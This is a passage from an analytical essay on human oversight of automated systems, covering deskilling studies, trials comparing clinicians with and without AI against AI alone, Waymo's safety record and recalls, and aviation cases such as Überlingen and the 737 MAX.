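Handoffs may have contributed indirectly. A car that has to keep driving safely for 10 seconds after it signals the driver to take over, and then stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond, needs better sensors than one that can rely on its driver at every moment. The added cost is one reason for a manufacturer to prefer level 2.

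The supervised system BMW now sells in the iX3 is not obviously safer than the one it replaced. BMW promised that the old system would warn drivers before handing back control at 60 km/h. With the new one, drivers may have to take over at more than twice that speed without warning.

### Losing a skill

A driver who takes over usually still knows how to drive. But in jobs where the machine has done most of the work for years, the person may have become worse at doing it, as Bainbridge feared.

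In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft manually, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

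Air France 447 partly fits this pattern, because recognising a false reading is one of the skills that had faded. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career. Pilots who did badly may have been no better ten years earlier, so the study gives better evidence of which skills are weak than of whether automation weakened them.

A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

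If the AI caused that drop, it is a large effect for three months. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the second period were different. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI in that period, which is also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps they had begun to search less carefully even when using AI, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall is also surprisingly quick for a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A change of habit, such as waiting for the AI's marker to appear, seems more likely to me than lost ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

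### Never acquiring it

A beginner who learns with AI has no earlier skill to lose. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied this case in programming in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper based on work at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it.

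The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to supervise a coding agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance, so they learned less for little or no gain in speed.

Participants who had the assistant write all the code tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas and wrote the code themselves did about as well as people without AI. These subgroups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it measured what people had learned in about an hour. A programmer who uses the library every week for a year might catch up.

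Random assignment makes this the best evidence of the three that AI affects skill, although it covers the shortest period. It also concerns failure to learn a skill, while the other two concern the loss of one. An experienced doctor who has got worse can practise without the machine and probably recover quickly. Someone who never learned the job needs to be taught it, and practice sessions help much less. The Air France pilots likewise lacked training in flying manually at high altitude. More hours of ordinary hand-flying at low altitude would not have taught them how the aircraft handles at 35,000 feet.

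The second problem is also harder for an employer to notice. A hospital with records from before it bought an AI system can see its doctors' results fall. A new doctor who trained with AI from the first day has no earlier results for comparison, and looks normal beside colleagues who trained the same way. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to test new doctors against a fixed standard while they work without AI.

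### Counting the handoffs that worked

Accident reports can explain in detail how a handoff failed, but not how often handoffs fail, because nobody files a report when a driver takes back control safely. Suppose a regulator knows of 20 crashes that followed a handoff. The crash rate would be an alarming one in 1,000 if drivers made 20,000 handoffs in total, but one in a million if they made 20 million.

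The French investigators of the Air France 447 crash also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews all kept control. This suggests that, at least among flights that left enough data to study, most crews can manage this handoff, even though the Air France 447 crew did not.

A regulator would also need to compare handoffs with ordinary driving. Drivers crash in roadworks without automation too, so a handoff there is a problem only if it leads to more crashes. Some handoffs also end well only by luck. A participant in the British study who pulled away without checking a mirror, with Tetris still running, would count as a success if no other car happened to be there. The regulator should therefore count near misses, hard braking and sudden swerves as well as crashes.

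Level 3 cars already record much of the data needed. Under the UN regulation, the automated system cannot switch on unless a recorder of interactions between the car and the driver is working. If manufacturers reported every transition demand and what happened in the next minute, regulators could calculate directly how often handoffs end in a crash. To be 95% confident that fewer than one handoff in 100,000 does, they would need about 300,000 in a row without one, which will take longer to collect now that Mercedes and BMW have left the market.

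## Does a person with AI decide better than AI alone?

Accuracy is a reason to leave a decision to a person only if the person, using AI, decides better than the AI would alone. Many of the studies people cite on this point instead measured whether people decide better with AI than without it.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a doctor and an AI each read the same 100 scans. Both are right on 74 and wrong on 4. Only the AI is right on 16, and only the doctor is right on 6. The doctor alone scores 80 and the AI alone scores 90.

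Now the doctor sees the AI's answer to every scan and makes the final decision. When they disagree, she accepts the AI's answer on 10 of the 16 scans where it is right, and keeps her own on 4 of the 6 where she is right. Together they score 74 + 10 + 4 = 88.

| Comparison | Scores | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor with AI against doctor alone | 88 and 80 | Gain of 8 |
| Doctor with AI against AI alone | 88 and 90 | Loss of 2 |
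| Doctor with AI against the better of the two | 88 and 90 | Loss of 2 |

The last two rows are the same only because the AI is the better reader. If the AI alone scored 70 and the pair scored 78, the pair would score 8 more than the AI but 2 less than the doctor.

A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case needs to compare a doctor using AI with the doctor alone, while one deciding whether a doctor should review the AI's answers needs to compare the pair with the AI alone. Researchers call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over both the person alone and the AI alone "synergy". Synergy was possible here because at least one of the two, the doctor or the AI, was right on 96 of the scans.

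### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

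The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (−0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (+0.46). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

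The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of a person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant.

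These experiments are now old, and mostly tested AI that doesn't generate text. Even at the time, the overall loss was not consistent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no clear effect either way in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

A more useful update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduces this second difference to −0.20, but it remains statistically significant. AI alone did much better than people alone on decision tasks and about as well on creation tasks.

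Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than you would expect from the number of papers. The method also makes synergy slightly harder to find. If two equally good judges take a short test, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that higher score. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. I would still take the loss seriously, because it appears in two sets of studies that barely overlap.

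### One reader or two in breast screening

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

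*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
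| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The improvement in detection was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists did 44% less reading. Dropping the second reader for every woman would have reduced reading by only about 50%.

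MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists without it. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI, because the trial had no AI-only group.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing that. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, could then work out how many cancers each combination would have found among 55,581 women: 250 for the two radiologists, 246 for the AI alone, 261 for one radiologist and the AI, and 269 for all three.

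Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers. But when any reader can flag a case, adding a reader can never reduce the number of cancers found, and it also gives people more cases to discuss. The "AI alone" result also depended on people, because radiologists still discussed the cases the AI flagged.

### Radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion

In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI could not sway the radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when an AI can. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

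Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 46%.

This is a direct form of automation bias, since the evidence against the suggestion was on the screen. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. However, every radiologist saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 misleading cases they would have got wrong without them. A real screening tool should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. MASAI could produce good results even with biased readers if its AI was usually right.

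Radiologists can also give an AI's output too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one common measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes the result to this "automation neglect", according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

### Doctors with a language model

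Much of the current debate started with the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Scores covered the doctors' reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

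That comparison was a little unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors got no training in how to use it. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three attempts at the cases.

Later trials gave doctors more structured help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 that set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, using the same kind of cases and scoring. Doctors scored 85% if they consulted it first and 82% if they answered first, compared with 75% without it. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

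When the doctor answered first, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. A second opinion is less useful if either party has influenced the other.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) also made all three comparisons, using a newer model, GPT-5. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave open-ended diagnoses for difficult cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Access to GPT-5's suggestions raised accuracy from 37.2% to 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

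In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of them and left 93 wrong, so the main problem was rejecting good advice. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. This is weak evidence that participants resist bad advice, because the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that cites medical texts for its answers. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, saw the system's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the doctors reconsidering their answers. The AI's accuracy on its own, calculated from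 the published counts, was about 87.5%.

| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with sources | 71% | 83% | About 87% |

The tasks and scoring differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are very meaningful. Doctors with AI score below the AI alone in every row. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, also found that teams of clinicians and AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones.

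All four trials used written cases, which favour the AI because someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review also includes older models, so 33% is probably too low for current ones, but the effect of realism is a good reason not to apply the figures in the last column directly to a clinic.

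#### A trial with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The clinics employ clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Half of the 103 officers had a language model checking their notes during visits. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

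Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may have little visible effect on patients when about 98% of them avoid treatment failure anyway. The trial compared officers with and without AI, so it too can't show whether officers with AI decided better than the AI would have alone.

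### Ignored alerts

Doctors were rejecting computer advice long before language models existed. Hospital prescribing software warns about allergies, duplicate drugs and doses that are too high for a patient's kidneys. Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 such alerts for outpatients in 2014 and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

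The averages hide a large difference between allergy and kidney alerts. Clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides for every kind of alert would pressure doctors to obey many useless allergy warnings. It would do better to remove those warnings and find out why doctors ignore the kidney ones.

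The Kenyan trial shows that better advice alone does not solve the problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

### When a second judge helps

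A person who reviews an AI's answers improves the result only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong in 48 of 736 answers, and doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of those. In another 171, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and doctors failed to adopt the right answer in 61. Compared with using the AI's answers alone, the doctors corrected 31 mistakes and introduced 61. To break even, they would have had to accept the AI's answer in about 82% of those 171 cases instead of 64%. With a more accurate AI, that share would have to be higher, because there would be fewer mistakes to correct.

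A reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the AI. If the doctor in the 100-scan example had been wrong on every scan that the AI got wrong, she could have corrected none of its errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) treats this overlap of errors as one limit on what a team can achieve. Anchoring on the AI's answer can lead the doctor to repeat its errors, but the evidence is mixed on whether she should answer before seeing it. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, and *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together.

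A reviewer may also have information that the AI lacks. A doctor can notice that a patient is struggling to breathe, or learn that he stopped taking his tablets last week, just as the engineer in the checkout example could phone the bank. Trials that use written cases remove most of this advantage, because the doctor and the AI are given the same text, so they may underestimate what a doctor adds at the bedside.

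Even a reviewer who makes different errors from the AI and has extra information must be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study used the cited sources to judge this, which helped them reject wrong answers when the sources looked weak but misled them when the sources looked convincing. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not vary source quality at random.

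The AI's own confidence can be a better guide if it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence did this. When the confidence was informative, people working with the AI were more likely to score higher than either they or the AI did alone. A developer could therefore improve joint decisions without making the AI more accurate.

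### Giving every case to both, or dividing the cases

If an AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, the doctor does not have to review every case. Suppose the AI has high confidence in 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 686 of them right. It has low confidence in the other 300 and gets 210 right, so alone it gets 896 right. The doctor would get 240 of the low-confidence cases right. If the AI decides the high-confidence cases and the doctor decides the rest, they get 686 + 240 = 926 right.

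Now suppose the doctor reviews everything with the AI's answer in view. She corrects 5 of the AI's 14 confident mistakes but wrongly overrules 20 of its 686 right answers. They get 245 of the unsure cases right by working together. The total is 686 + 5 − 20 + 245 = 916 correct answers. Dividing the cases between the doctor and the AI gives ten more correct answers and saves the doctor 700 reviews.

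But the division leaves all 14 confident mistakes uncorrected, because no person reviews them. If those are missed cancers, and the 20 wrongly overruled answers only lead to an extra scan, a hospital might reasonably prefer 916 to 926. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the total.

Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. His team found that AI help worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse. MASAI is a cautious version in which a clinician always reads the case and the AI's score determines whether a second one does. Some diagnostic devices already decide without a human reader.

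Dividing cases may also help radiologists detect cancer, because they miss fewer cancers when cancers are common, and the cases that an AI passes on will contain a higher share of them. But they would see few ordinary cases, which might weaken the skills they need to check the AI.

There is still little direct evidence for dividing work between a person and AI. The 2024 meta-analysis contained only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to each in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI divided the labour, including in comparison with the better of the two working alone. However, this category includes dividing a task into parts as well as dividing cases, and the experiments with divided labour may have differed from the others in other ways. I think dividing the work is more promising than joint review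 where the AI is stronger overall, but researchers need to compare the two directly.

### The trial arms that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign comparable cases to five arms:

- doctors with their usual resources
- doctors who answer, then reconsider without AI
- the AI alone
- doctors who see the AI's answer to every case
- doctors and AI with the cases divided by the AI's confidence.

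The second arm would show how much of the gain comes from thinking again, which Chanda and colleagues could not separate from the AI's help. The AI-alone arm need not put patients at risk. In a first stage, researchers could store the AI's answers without showing them to anyone, let doctors treat patients as usual, and compare the answers with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. This would measure the AI's accuracy but not what happens to patients when its decision takes effect.

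The AI should work from the information available in a real clinic, including incomplete notes, instead of a tidy summary. Researchers should count the AI mistakes that doctors corrected and the right answers that doctors changed to wrong ones, and weight both by the harm to patients.

The AI-alone arm also has to be much larger than in past studies. Everett and colleagues based theirs on 30 responses. If the AI alone is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working with it is right in 92%, a trial needs about 3,200 cases in each of these two arms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each doctor handles many cases, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other.

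New models will appear before such a trial ends. Researchers can run a new model on the stored cases in a day, provided the cases weren't in its training data. They can't update the arms where doctors use the model as quickly, because a new model makes different mistakes and doctors have to learn to spot them.

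## What happens when no person is the fallback?

Some machines already decide and act with nobody assigned to catch their errors in time. They drive passengers around cities, pull fighter jets out of dives, screen patients for eye disease and adjust insulin doses overnight. Waymo's driverless taxis have the best-documented record.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's level 4 cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reports that they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Newer figures from Waymo run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five areas:

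| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on only about three serious Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. A few more serious crashes would still leave a very large gap.

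### How the benchmark works

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. The benchmark includes passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, except freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The benchmark counts vehicles that crash rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

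People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so an error in the adjustment could not explain most of the reduction.

The benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. This makes it suitable for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average driver, but it doesn't show that the robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo could not find public mileage data for taxi drivers, who might be a fairer comparison. Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

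Waymo's own researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. One of them, Trent Victor, had led the Volvo track experiments in which drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest improvement was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

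The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did a more independent check. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

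IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but this can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do. The strong evidence is therefore limited to Waymo's cars on city streets.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

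Waymo does not claim a lower death rate, because its cars have not driven far enough. At Norman's figure of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. An equally safe driver would cause no deaths over that distance about 7% of the time, so even zero deaths would not quite meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Serious crashes include fatal ones, so at most about three of Waymo's crashes were fatal. Its death rate could therefore be lower than, equal to or higher than the human rate.

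Some deaths are also weak evidence about the software. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would count his death against Waymo, even if no driver in the Waymo could have avoided the collision.

### Floods, school buses and closed freeways

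Crash statistics miss a dangerous manoeuvre that happens to hit nobody. Waymo's recalls reveal several.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo temporarily narrowed its cars' operating domain that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

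The cars' behavior around school buses has been harder to fix. US drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on before the bus had finished, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

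Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 cases of cars entering construction zones before a recall in June. The software could let a car enter a closed zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A driver supervising a level 2 car can at least grab the wheel, but one Waymo passenger, quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), said he "felt utterly helpless" as the car drove through cones and swerved round trucks.

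Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July. After more incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Another recall followed within days (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

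The 82% figure leaves out freeways, so none of this contradicts it. It does show that a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will perform on another kind of road. One strength of a stated operating domain is that Waymo could remove every freeway from its service at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Its weakness is that a lane that workers closed an hour ago may still look open on the map, so the car has to recognise that the cones mark a closure.

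### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations. The staff don't monitor the cars continuously or drive them, and a car can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 were constantly busy, they could give each ride less than two minutes of help on average, so they can't be doing much of the driving.

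Remote staff may still matter in the few situations where a crash is most likely. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on an investigation of seven companies in 2026, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Outsiders therefore can't separate the cars' contribution to Waymo's crash record from the remote staff's. But the companies told Markey's office that their cars often stop safely, usually at the side of the road, if they lose contact, which makes the car the fallback, at least by design.

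On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were on. An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

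Markey's office reasonably takes the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. But the car had already stopped in the right place, and it started moving again because of a person's answer. For a question like this, a rule that the car stays stopped until the signals are off is safer than asking someone 1,000 miles away.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

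A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness because the force drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, however loud. Other pilots become disoriented or focus on a target for too long. The US Air Force has attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground.

The Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The computer repeatedly works out the path the jet would take if it pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the jet is about to run out of room to pull up, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

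The system's designers ranked its goals in an unusual order: first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until after an alert pilot would have acted. Pilots who are flying low on purpose almost never notice it, so they have little reason to switch it off. They can also override it.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at full power. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it up. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

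This is better evidence than most claims about accidents that didn't happen, because flight recordings show how close each jet was to the ground and whether the pilot had reacted. But a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. The system can't rescue a jet flying too slowly to climb, and it can't avoid a mast missing from its map.

### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend, though the pilots do the flying. The units on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

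On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller was covering two workstations alone, with some of his equipment down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

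The controller didn't know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS, and he repeated his own. German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup.

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, and probably also if both had ignored it, since the controller had told only one of them to descend. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other did not. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them something different. Airbus went further and developed an autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself.

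The fighter jet system is designed to avoid this conflict. It performs the manoeuvre itself, and the decision doesn't depend on a second aircraft or on someone at a screen who can't see what the computer is doing.

### The 737 MAX

MCAS, the software Shneiderman uses as his example of excessive automation, is an odd case here because Boeing did count on a person as the fallback. Boeing expected pilots to correct the software but hadn't told them about it.

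Boeing added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like older 737s when the nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. If its single sensor wrongly indicated the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down, paused after the pilot corrected it, and pushed again. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

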